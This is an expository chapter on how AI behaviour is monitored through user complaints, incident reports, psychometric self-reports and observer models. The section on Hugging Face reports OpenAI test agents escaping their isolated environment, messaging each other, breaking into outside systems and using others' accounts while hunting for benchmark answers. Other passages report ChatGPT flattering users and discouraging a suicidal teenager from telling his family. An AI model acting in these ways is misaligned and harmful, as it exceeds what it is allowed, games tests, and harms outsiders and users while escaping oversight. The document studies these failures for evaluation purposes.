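Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) points out that models often feel odd during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of them encouraging. He also quotes Jeff Bezos's advice that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Testing that advice would require a record that includes the anecdotes that turned out to be wrong.

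An invented example shows why such a record matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. In 100 updates, they will be uneasy about eight bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance of having a serious problem. If they were uneasy about only 10% of the good updates, the chance would be 47%.

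Even a 23% chance that an update is bad could justify a delay. If a delay would reveal the problem, it is worthwhile whenever a bad launch does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as holding back a good update, which is probably true for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. It had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few for a good estimate. OpenAI could get more data by recording the testers' opinion of every candidate version before anyone sees the other results.

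The value of the testers' unease also depends on how specific it was, and the accounts differ on this. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

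If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific suspicion that it could have tested before launch. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Cancelling the update because of a vague feeling would have been hard to defend, but checking whether the model flattered people would have taken only a few days. Even without hindsight, OpenAI could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to look more closely.

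### Hugging Face as an affected outsider

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a benchmark of hacking skills, with some safeguards turned off, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software. No customer was using the agents, so this wasn't deployed behaviour. But Hugging Face was an informant in the full sense, because it was an outsider that the agents had affected without its agreement.

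The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's first announcement (2026), and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Details of the contacts between the two companies come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
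|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | | Agents' activity causes an outage. The security team makes repairs without grasping the significance of the messages, and testing resumes |
| 9–13 July | Agents break in. The security team detects them and cuts off their access | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible | Contacts Hugging Face about the attack |
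| 19 July | | A security alert prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked certain stolen credentials | Realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

Hugging Face therefore knew about the intrusion at least six days before OpenAI's alert. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later account partly supports this, since an internal alert did start the investigation. But by then Hugging Face had stopped the agents and told the public about them, and OpenAI made the connection only when it asked for help with the credentials.

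Hugging Face's report was accurate about what happened to its systems. The company concluded from a log of more than 17,000 actions that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. It was less accurate about where the agents came from, suggesting either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. The main model responsible was an unreleased research model inside OpenAI. Hugging Face also couldn't tell why the agents had come. OpenAI had the models' chains of thought and found that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

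Other affected outsiders knew less about the incident. OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the owners. People can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. An affected company's account can also be misread. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cloud company Modal Labs said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the agent had got in through a customer's unsecured application.

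OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Citing the company's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them. The independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, are of limited help in explaining why because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the observation in May and the days in which OpenAI discovered its role.

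Hugging Face was also an unusually capable informant. It had a security team, automatic monitoring and detailed logs, and it could publish its findings to an audience that included OpenAI. By contrast, a job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects may suspect an error but has only the rejection letter as evidence.

### Where people can send reports

An *incident database* is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on news stories. Its editors group stories about the same event into one entry, which reduces double counting. Researchers can search it for earlier examples of a problem, but they mostly find what journalists thought worth covering, which may not include a chatbot that slightly misleads thousands of people.

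*Flaw-reporting schemes* come from computer security. A company publishes an address for reports and rules for testers, and it may promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The reporter supplies the steps to reproduce the flaw. After the intrusion, OpenAI made a report of this kind to a software supplier about a weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited. These schemes work well when the same steps produce the same failure and the supplier can fix it. They are harder to use for a tendency such as flattery, which may appear in one conversation but not the next, and which the company may not consider a flaw.

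People can also complain to a regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission in the United States. Regulators can demand internal records that users and journalists could not obtain, which makes complaints valuable for harms that leave little trace on the user's side. But a regulator may not investigate a single complaint, and the person who sent it may never learn what happened to it.

These channels would be more useful if reports contained the same basic information. A post that says "ChatGPT has gone mad" doesn't identify the model version, the user's settings or what the chatbot wrote.

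### M-CARE and the case report

Doctors use a standard format, the case report, to describe a single unusual patient. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts it to AI models. Jeong points out that doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of reports about unusual infections in previously healthy young men. The doctors had recorded enough for others to see the resemblance, though no single report could have established a new disease.

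An M-CARE report has 13 sections. The early ones record the model's version, its system prompt, how the observer reached it, what prompted the report and how the observer collected the evidence. Later ones propose a diagnosis, consider alternative explanations and suggest treatment. Each case also gets an evidence level:

1. self-reported or anecdotal observation
2. structured observation with partial controls
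3. a controlled experiment
4. a controlled experiment that another group has replicated.

Jeong applies the format to 20 cases, placing eight at level 1, eleven at level 2, one at level 3 and none at level 4. The GPT-4o update, case 16, is at level 2, which seems too generous. Jeong's sources are OpenAI's public statements, and users contributed uncontrolled observations, which belong at level 1 by Jeong's own definition. OpenAI's A/B test was more structured, but its results favoured the update.

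The diagnosis in case 16 also goes further than the evidence. Jeong writes that ChatGPT's "Shell", meaning the instructions around the model, didn't cause the flattery. OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, so the instructions at least affected how strong it was. They may not have caused it, but nobody has published a test that would rule them out.

The level 1 cases are weaker still, because all eight come from one AI agent's reports about itself. In one, the agent recorded that it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and had never asked for clarification. Jeong names this "Clarification Aversion Syndrome" and calls it readily treatable, because the agent reported no need to redo work during a ten-day trial of a new rule about asking. The agent's own figures imply that it had to redo work about seven times in the original 30 days. At that rate, a ten-day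 period with no redone work would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

Jeong acknowledges that several of the agent's "conditions" may be aspects of a single pattern, that one research group wrote all the cases and that nobody has replicated them independently. Until someone does, the medical names make the causes seem better understood than they are. The descriptive sections are more useful than the names. If everyone who complained about GPT-4o had recorded the date, the settings and the full conversation, OpenAI could have sorted the complaints much faster.

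### The comparison with drug side effects

Drug regulators have decades of experience with unsolicited reports. In Britain, doctors have been able to report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, a few years after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and patients can now do so too. They don't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Regulators need these reports because a trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that occurs once in 10,000. Launch tests of a chatbot can miss rare problems for the same reason.

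Regulators know that most side effects go unreported, so they don't treat the number of reports as the number of cases. One of their methods compares the mix of reports for different drugs:

reporting ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the effect) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose people send 400 reports about chatbot A, and 60 of them (15%) say it encouraged someone to stop taking medicine. Among 4,000 reports about other chatbots, 120 (3%) say the same. The reporting ratio is 15% divided by 3%, or 5, which is a good reason to investigate A. The calculation doesn't require the number of conversations, which outsiders seldom know, but unrelated complaints can distort it. If a technical fault in A then prompts 800 more complaints, the medicine share falls to 5% and the ratio to about 1.7, although A's behaviour towards patients hasn't changed.

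Drugs are in some respects easier to monitor than chatbots. A drug's ingredients stay the same from month to month, while a chatbot can change, and regulators can often estimate how many people took the drug. A doctor who reports a reaction can usually tell it from an ordinary headache, but a chatbot's user may not recognise bad advice.

Reports about chatbots also have advantages over reports about drugs. A user can submit the exact words of a conversation, whereas a patient's reaction is over by the time a regulator hears of it. Rolling back a model can help show whether an update caused a problem, much as doctors sometimes stop a drug to see whether a symptom goes away. For GPT-4o, comparing the two versions would have been an imperfect test because the one OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

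### The missing denominator

Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use gives a reported rate, which can move in the opposite direction from the true rate. In an invented example, a company receives 200 reports of a harmful behaviour in a year with 10 million conversations, then 300 reports the next year in 30 million conversations. The reported rate has halved, from 20 to 10 per million conversations, and the company might announce that its product has become safer.

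The true rate also depends on what share of incidents people report:

true rate = reports / (share reported × conversations)

Users might report 2% of incidents in the first year and 0.5% in the second, perhaps because the company moved the report button into a menu.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 300 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reported rate per million | 20 | 10 |
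| Share of incidents reported | 2% | 0.5% |
| Actual incidents | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| True rate per million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The behaviour has become twice as common. If the share reported had fallen only to 1%, the true rate would have stayed the same. So even if the company knows the number of conversations, it can't claim any improvement unless it also knows that the share reported fell by less than half.

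A company can estimate the share from its logs, by counting incidents in a random sample of conversations. Outsiders can sometimes use a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose that in the first year a separate public database received 150 reports of the same behaviour, and three of them matched reports that the company had received. If the two sets of reports are independent, the number of incidents is about

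(200 × 150) / 3 = 10,000

With only three matches, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The reports are also unlikely to be independent, because people are more likely to report a shocking experience to both places. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Reports and logs can differ enormously even when both are accurate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second number is more than 10,000 times the first, but the two count different things. The newspaper looked for crises connected with a chatbot, while OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs of illness,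 including people who would have been ill without using a chatbot, so neither figure estimates how many people ChatGPT harmed.

### Publicity, duplicates and false reports

News coverage can lead to more reports even when the product hasn't changed. Once people had read that ChatGPT was flattering its users, they had a reason to look for flattery and a name for it. Some made up silly ideas to see whether it would praise them. Their posts are good evidence that the model would praise a silly idea, but poor evidence of how often it flattered people who weren't testing it.

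The dates of the conversations can help show whether a rise in reports comes from publicity or from a real change in the AI. If a news story prompts people to send in old conversations, the incidents will be spread over earlier months, whereas if an update caused the problem, they will cluster after its release. Researchers should therefore ask when each conversation took place rather than rely on the date of the report. This works only if people have kept their old conversations, and they may remember recent ones better.

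One incident can also look like several when different articles describe it. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a Reddit user who said he was going to stop taking his medication and received a similar reply. Both articles probably describe the same post, but a careless researcher would count two incidents. Matching the wording of the chatbot's replies would catch many duplicates, but it might also merge separate incidents, since a model can give nearly the same reply to thousands of people.

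A screenshot proves little on its own, because anyone can edit one. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message or custom instruction telling the chatbot to agree with everything. A link to the conversation on the company's site is harder to fake, though it may not show the user's settings. A false report may also be an honest mistake, as when someone blames a model for a fault in the app or for advice that they misremember.

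### What a single verified case can prove

One verified case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, however many other tests ran without trouble. Before July 2026, OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to keep its agents away from other companies. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that this environment could fail, and that OpenAI's monitoring could miss the failure for days.

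A case with a full record can also suggest why something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the conversations of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Tests with one question and one answer can't detect this weakness. The case also gave OpenAI a reason to improve the safeguards before anyone knew how many other people were affected.

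A single case is limited evidence of how common a behaviour is, and how limited depends on how the case was found. If a researcher picks 1,000 conversations at random and finds a dangerous reply in one, a company's claim that such replies occur once in 10 million conversations is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of finding one would be about one in 10,000. A viral post could be consistent with the same claim, because it may come from a far larger pool of conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Even if each of them had only one conversation a week, a behaviour that occurred once in 10 million conversations would produce about 50 cases a week, and a single shocking one could reach millions of readers.

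## Language models as informants about themselves and each other

People report a problem only when they notice it and bother to describe it. A developer could instead ask a model about its own behaviour, or have other models talk to it and rate it, thousands of times a day at little cost. Such reports would be very useful if they predicted what people see when they use the model.

### How a model fills in a questionnaire

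Most researchers start with questionnaires written for people, usually ones that measure the *Big Five* personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). They send the model a statement such as "Tends to be quiet" and ask it to reply with a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Software reverses the scores for statements that describe the opposite of a trait, then averages the scores for each trait. Researchers can put each statement in a new conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next, and they can repeat each statement as often as they like.

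Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, compared chatbots' self-reported personalities with users' ratings. They created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each instructed to show an extreme level of one trait while doing one of five jobs, such as planning a trip or conducting a job interview. The chatbots filled in three Big Five questionnaires. Then 500 people each did a task with one chatbot and rated its personality.

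A chatbot's scores on the three questionnaires agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.85. They agreed much less with users' ratings, at 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other traits. One likely reason is that the tasks gave some traits little chance to show. For example, an interviewer with a list of questions has many chances to be rude but few to be outgoing. In the job interviews, users rated the chatbots with agreeable instructions 4.20 out of 5 for agreeableness, and those with disagreeable instructions 1.57. For extraversion, the corresponding ratings were 3.70 and 3.40. The chatbots also had their personality instructions in the prompt when they answered the questionnaires, so their self-reports could just repeat those instructions.

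The true agreement between chatbots' self-reports and users' ratings may be stronger than these correlations, because only one person rated each chatbot. If two users' ratings of the same chatbot would have correlated at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.24 with self-report would imply a true correlation of about 0.44. But the self-reports also failed to predict how good users found the experience, with no correlation stronger than 0.17 for any trait in any task. Users' own personality ratings predicted this much better, with a correlation as high as 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. This comparison favours the users' ratings, because the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the experience, and someone who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks for everything.

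### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

Zou and colleagues' result might mean only that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. An item about enjoying parties, for example, has little relevance to a travel planner. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

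Contreras then looked for groups of items on which models' answers rose and fell together, as Kearns did with benchmark scores. This gave five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and firm opinions) and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help). Different halves of the data gave nearly the same five traits, and a model's answers hardly changed from run to run.

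Contreras measured behaviour by sending 20 ordinary requests five times each to all 25 models, which gave 2,500 replies. The requests invited these behaviours without requiring them. Three language models rated the replies, each skipping those from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and each model's human score came from about 37 ratings. The table gives the correlations across models.

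| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-reports didn't match either group's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity was the partial exception, although self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

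With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The verbosity correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The average correlation across traits is more dependable, and even its upper limit of 0.18 is low. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so their unreliability can't explain the low average.

Another of Contreras's results suggests that the models' answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Sixty items described a situation and offered four responses instead of a scale. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the ordinary items about the same subjects (average correlation −0.07). The close agreement between Zou and colleagues' three questionnaires is therefore weak evidence of a stable personality, because all three used the same kind of rating scale.

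### Intentions about a particular task

Big Five traits predict specific actions only weakly, even in people. Stated intentions are better predictors, so someone's answer to "Do you intend to go running on Saturday?" tells you more about whether they will run than their conscientiousness score does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions regarding the task they were about to do.

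There were four tasks:

- a card game in which turning over more cards risks a loss
- a test of sycophancy based on Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity
- a test of honesty about how confident the model is in its answers
- a test of implicit bias, which measures how far the model links social groups with stereotypes.

Each model did each task under 54 sets of conditions, which differed in the randomness setting, the system prompt and which of two opposite policies the questions described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. For each model, the researchers then tested whether the conditions that produced stronger stated intentions also produced more of the matching behaviour.

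When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation across the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. The best correlation for a Big Five trait on any of these tasks was 0.07. On the implicit bias test, the correlation was −0.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Including the bias test lowers the average to 0.25.

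The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result seems to have come from the questionnaire. A model that had just answered questions about a policy tended to follow it, and the effect disappeared once those answers were no longer in the conversation. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour overall. For Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable between conversations but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

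The two studies from June 2026 don't conflict. Contreras asked general questions in separate conversations, and Kocielnik and colleagues also found little relationship between self-reports and behaviour under their most similar conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues also studied whether a model's behaviour changes with its self-reports, while Contreras studied whether differences between models' self-reports match differences in their behaviour. The first relationship can exist without the second, just as a woman may drive more carefully on days when she says she intends to, even if people who call themselves careful drivers are no more careful than others. A company choosing between models needs the second. The first could help a developer predict how a change of system prompt will affect one model, but only after checking that the relationship holds for that model and that task in separate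 conversations.

### Self-report and advice

Both studies looked at behaviour in short tasks or single requests. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried a setting closer to ordinary use, in which people ask for advice. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires to be about advice. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement about recommending that people do so. A language model used 155 such statements to write scenarios, each with two possible courses of action. Three people checked each scenario, which left 2,262, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

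In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people would wait. Grok 4 recommended booking immediately, since "life's too short to miss out on dream opportunities".

The researchers compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to their advice in scenarios on which people were divided. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale needn't correspond to giving impulsive advice in half of the scenarios. A more useful finding is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them gave more impulsive or more empathetic advice. This is further evidence against self-report, since the statements and the scenarios covered the same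 behaviour. But the scenarios are still a structured test. The prompts told the models to choose one action, whereas a chatbot would often discuss both or ask about details such as the user's savings.

### Observers in the roles of friends and colleagues

A model can't repeat another model's instructions if it never sees them. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) used this idea in a five-step procedure that adapted informant reports to language models.

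1. They gave GPT-4o a name, an age, a gender and a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait, which they expressed through adjectives such as "timid". They created 100 of these characters, the *subjects*.
2. They assigned each subject 15 *observers*, which were also GPT-4o but had no assigned personality. Five were friends, five were relatives and five knew the subject from work.
3. GPT-4o wrote five everyday scenarios for each pair, and the two acted them out in conversation.
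4. Each observer reread its conversations and rated the subject on a 50-item questionnaire. The subject also rated itself.
5. The researchers averaged the observers' ratings.

In one conversation, an older colleague called Jacob asks Ethan how to divide up a project's resources. Ethan's instructions gave him the lowest level of agreeableness. He replies that he isn't good at this kind of thing, suggests sharing the resources out evenly and apologises for not helping more. He rated his own agreeableness 1.7 out of 5, in line with his instructions, while his observers' ratings averaged 3.0. The observers seem more accurate, because Ethan is timid in this conversation but hardly disagreeable.

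Sixteen people each read five conversations and rated a subject. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Trait | People and self-report | People and observers | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
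| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Self-reports followed the assigned levels almost perfectly, but observers agreed better with people on three of the five traits. With only 16 human ratings, a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.76, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Results in an appendix to Huang and Hadfi's preprint somewhat strengthen the case for observers. Observers also agreed better with people on the same three traits with two other models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. For all three models and all five traits, the observers' scores were also closer to people's scores than the self-reports were.

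Huang and Hadfi recommend five to seven observers because adding more brought little improvement. They measured improvement by how well the averaged ratings matched the subjects' assigned levels and self-reports, but didn't test how many observers it takes to match human judgement. The effect of adding observers also varied by trait. The correlation with the assigned level rose sharply up to five observers for conscientiousness and settled at about 0.85, while for openness it stayed at around 0.60 however many observers they added.

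### How far the observers resemble human informants

Friends and relatives are useful informants because they have seen someone in many situations that no psychologist arranged. An observer that plays Ethan's cousin has only five short conversations to draw on. GPT-4o wrote the relationship, the scenarios and both sides of the dialogue, so the method is a structured test in the form of a conversation. It gives no information about how models behave in deployment, because no user with a purpose of their own takes part.

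Scripted roles also make differences between observers hard to interpret. Workplace observers rated subjects as slightly more conscientious than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated them as more agreeable than colleagues did. Huang and Hadfi suggest that subjects show different sides of their personality in different settings, as people do. But GPT-4o may also rate a "colleague" as hard-working because colleagues in its training data usually are. Researchers could test this by giving the workplace conversations to an observer with the role of a cousin. Its ratings would match the colleagues' if the conversations explain the difference, and the relatives' if the role does.

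The subjects also differ from real AI products. All 100 were GPT-4o with different instructions, so the study shows that observers can detect differences between characters that one model plays. People buying an AI system don't choose between such characters. Contreras's results are more relevant to their choice because the model judges rated 25 different models. The judges' ratings agreed moderately with people's (0.51). The judges were graders rather than informants, but this agreement suggests that a model can learn something useful about another model by reading its output, even though asking a model about itself reveals very little.

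### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

As with users' ratings, averaging removes only the errors that differ between observers. Suppose that each observer's rating of a subject consists of three parts:

rating = T + b + e

T is the true value, b is an error that all the observers make about this subject, and e is an error particular to one observer. If s is the typical size of e, the typical error of the average of n observers is

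√(b² + s²/n)

Adding observers shrinks the second term but leaves b unchanged. Suppose s is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and compare observers who have no shared error with observers who all rate a subject 0.6 points too high, perhaps because they mistake a confident tone for competence:

| Observers | Typical error with no shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
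| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

When observers share a bias, the error levels off after five to seven observers, and the average is still wrong by about two thirds of a point. The ratings settle at that stage because most of the independent error has gone, but a developer could mistake this for accuracy. Huang and Hadfi claim in their preprint that using five to seven observers "reduces systematic biases", but they correctly explain in the published version that averaging can't do this.

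A correlation can also hide a bias that all the observers share. If they rate every subject 0.6 points too high, the ranking of subjects doesn't change, so the correlation with human ratings could still be perfect. Such a bias would matter only to someone who needs the actual scores, such as a company that won't release a model above a certain score for flattery. If the observers overrate only some subjects, such as those that write like the observers, the ranking will be wrong too.

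Evidence from related tasks suggests that language models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They did so more often if they came from the same developer or were built on the same base model, and also if both were accurate. Choosing better observers may therefore make their mistakes more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

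n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between errors. With n = 10 and r = 0.21, the result is about 3.5. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. Fifteen observers built on one model may be worth fewer still, although the fact that they have different conversations with the subject makes some of their errors independent.

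Models also tend to agree on questions that divide people. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' most divisive scenarios, where people split almost evenly, on average at least 83% of ten models from different families recommended the same action, compared with an average majority of about 62% for ten coin tosses. In a Google Research post with the same title as the paper, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) report that leading models differ substantially in their average tendencies, such as how often they favour the assertive action. Both can be true because one or two dissenting models per scenario are enough to produce different averages. Still, a panel of models judging whether advice was too impulsive would probably show a consensus on a view that about half of people reject.

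Contreras's figures for responsiveness suggest that judges may share a bias with the models they rate. If a single quality, such as real helpfulness, explained the agreement among self-reports, judges and people, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. It was only 0.18. Judges and self-reports may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that models acquire in training and human readers don't share. With 25 models, the shortfall could also be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to validate self-reports against model judges, since the two could agree and both be wrong.

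Agreement between judges can overstate their accuracy, even when the judges work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels. Some of that gap may come from the human labels, because people disagree about how to apply a rubric.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For observer models, the examples could be conversations that several people have rated independently. Suppose the observers' average flattery rating on 100 such conversations is 0.6 points below the people's average. The developer could then add 0.6 to the observers' ratings of thousands of similar conversations. Adding more observers would not have justified this correction.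 The developer would need to recheck it for each new model, because the observers might respond differently to that model's style.

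## Combining tests, logs and reports

Test suites, conversation logs and informant reports can complement one another, much as a developer can use a few human ratings to correct thousands of ratings by observer models. In a *sequential design*, researchers use one source to follow up what another has suggested, which suits an investigation into a particular fault. In a *parallel design*, they collect evidence from several sources and weigh it together. A company that must decide within days whether to release an update can only weigh the evidence it already has.

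### From a complaint to a permanent test

One student in the MonitrLLM pilot complained that ChatGPT kept giving her new commands instead of adjusting the old ones. A developer could follow this up in four steps:

1. Read the transcript and turn the complaint into a precise description, such as "when a user asks to change one option of a command, the model changes other options too".
2. Write a targeted test that tries to reproduce the fault in many conversations, changing one feature at a time, such as the wording or the length of the conversation.
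3. Have a grader look for the fault in a random sample of logs, to estimate its prevalence.
4. Add the test to the evaluation suite, so that later models face it before release.

The second step resembles what Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call perturbation. They argue that researchers should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by observing them, disturbing their environment and interpreting the results. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. A test that scores only the discount would rate them equal. If the person who was threatened complained, a tester would know to score the method too.

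A report of a fault may be right even if a developer can't reproduce it. If the fault appears in 2% of suitable conversations, a developer who runs 50 of them has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and would need to run about 150 to bring that chance below 5%.

OpenAI began a sequence like this after the GPT-4o episode, when complaints led it to plan sycophancy tests for future launches. However, some faults are lost at every step. If users report 70% of the serious faults, testers reproduce 80% of those and the grader can recognise 90% of what remains, only about half of the serious faults make it through all three steps. Faults that nobody reports never enter the sequence, so developers also need to start from other sources, such as an automated search of the logs or a red teamer's discovery.

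### A memory test and an informant's account

Doctors who suspect dementia often have both a test score and an informant's account. Mackinnon and Mulligan (1998), in *Combining Cognitive Testing and Informant Report to Increase Accuracy in Screening for Dementia*, examined how best to combine them. They studied 106 patients at a geriatric hospital and a memory clinic in Geneva. Each patient took the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a brief test of mental functioning scored out of 30, and an informant filled in the 16-question IQCODE. A psychiatrist who hadn't seen either result diagnosed dementia in 58 of the patients.

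The researchers compared the measures by the *area under the curve*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with dementia scores worse than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMSE alone | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| IQCODE alone | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.99 |

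Adding the informant's answers to the MMSE therefore halved the share of such comparisons that came out wrong, from 8% to 4%. The weighted sum was

log-odds of dementia = −1.08 + 3.70 × IQCODE − 0.54 × MMSE

Suppose a patient scores 24 on the MMSE. If his wife's average rating on the IQCODE is 3.5, the log-odds are −1.09, which is a 25% chance of dementia. If her average is 4.2, the chance is 82%.

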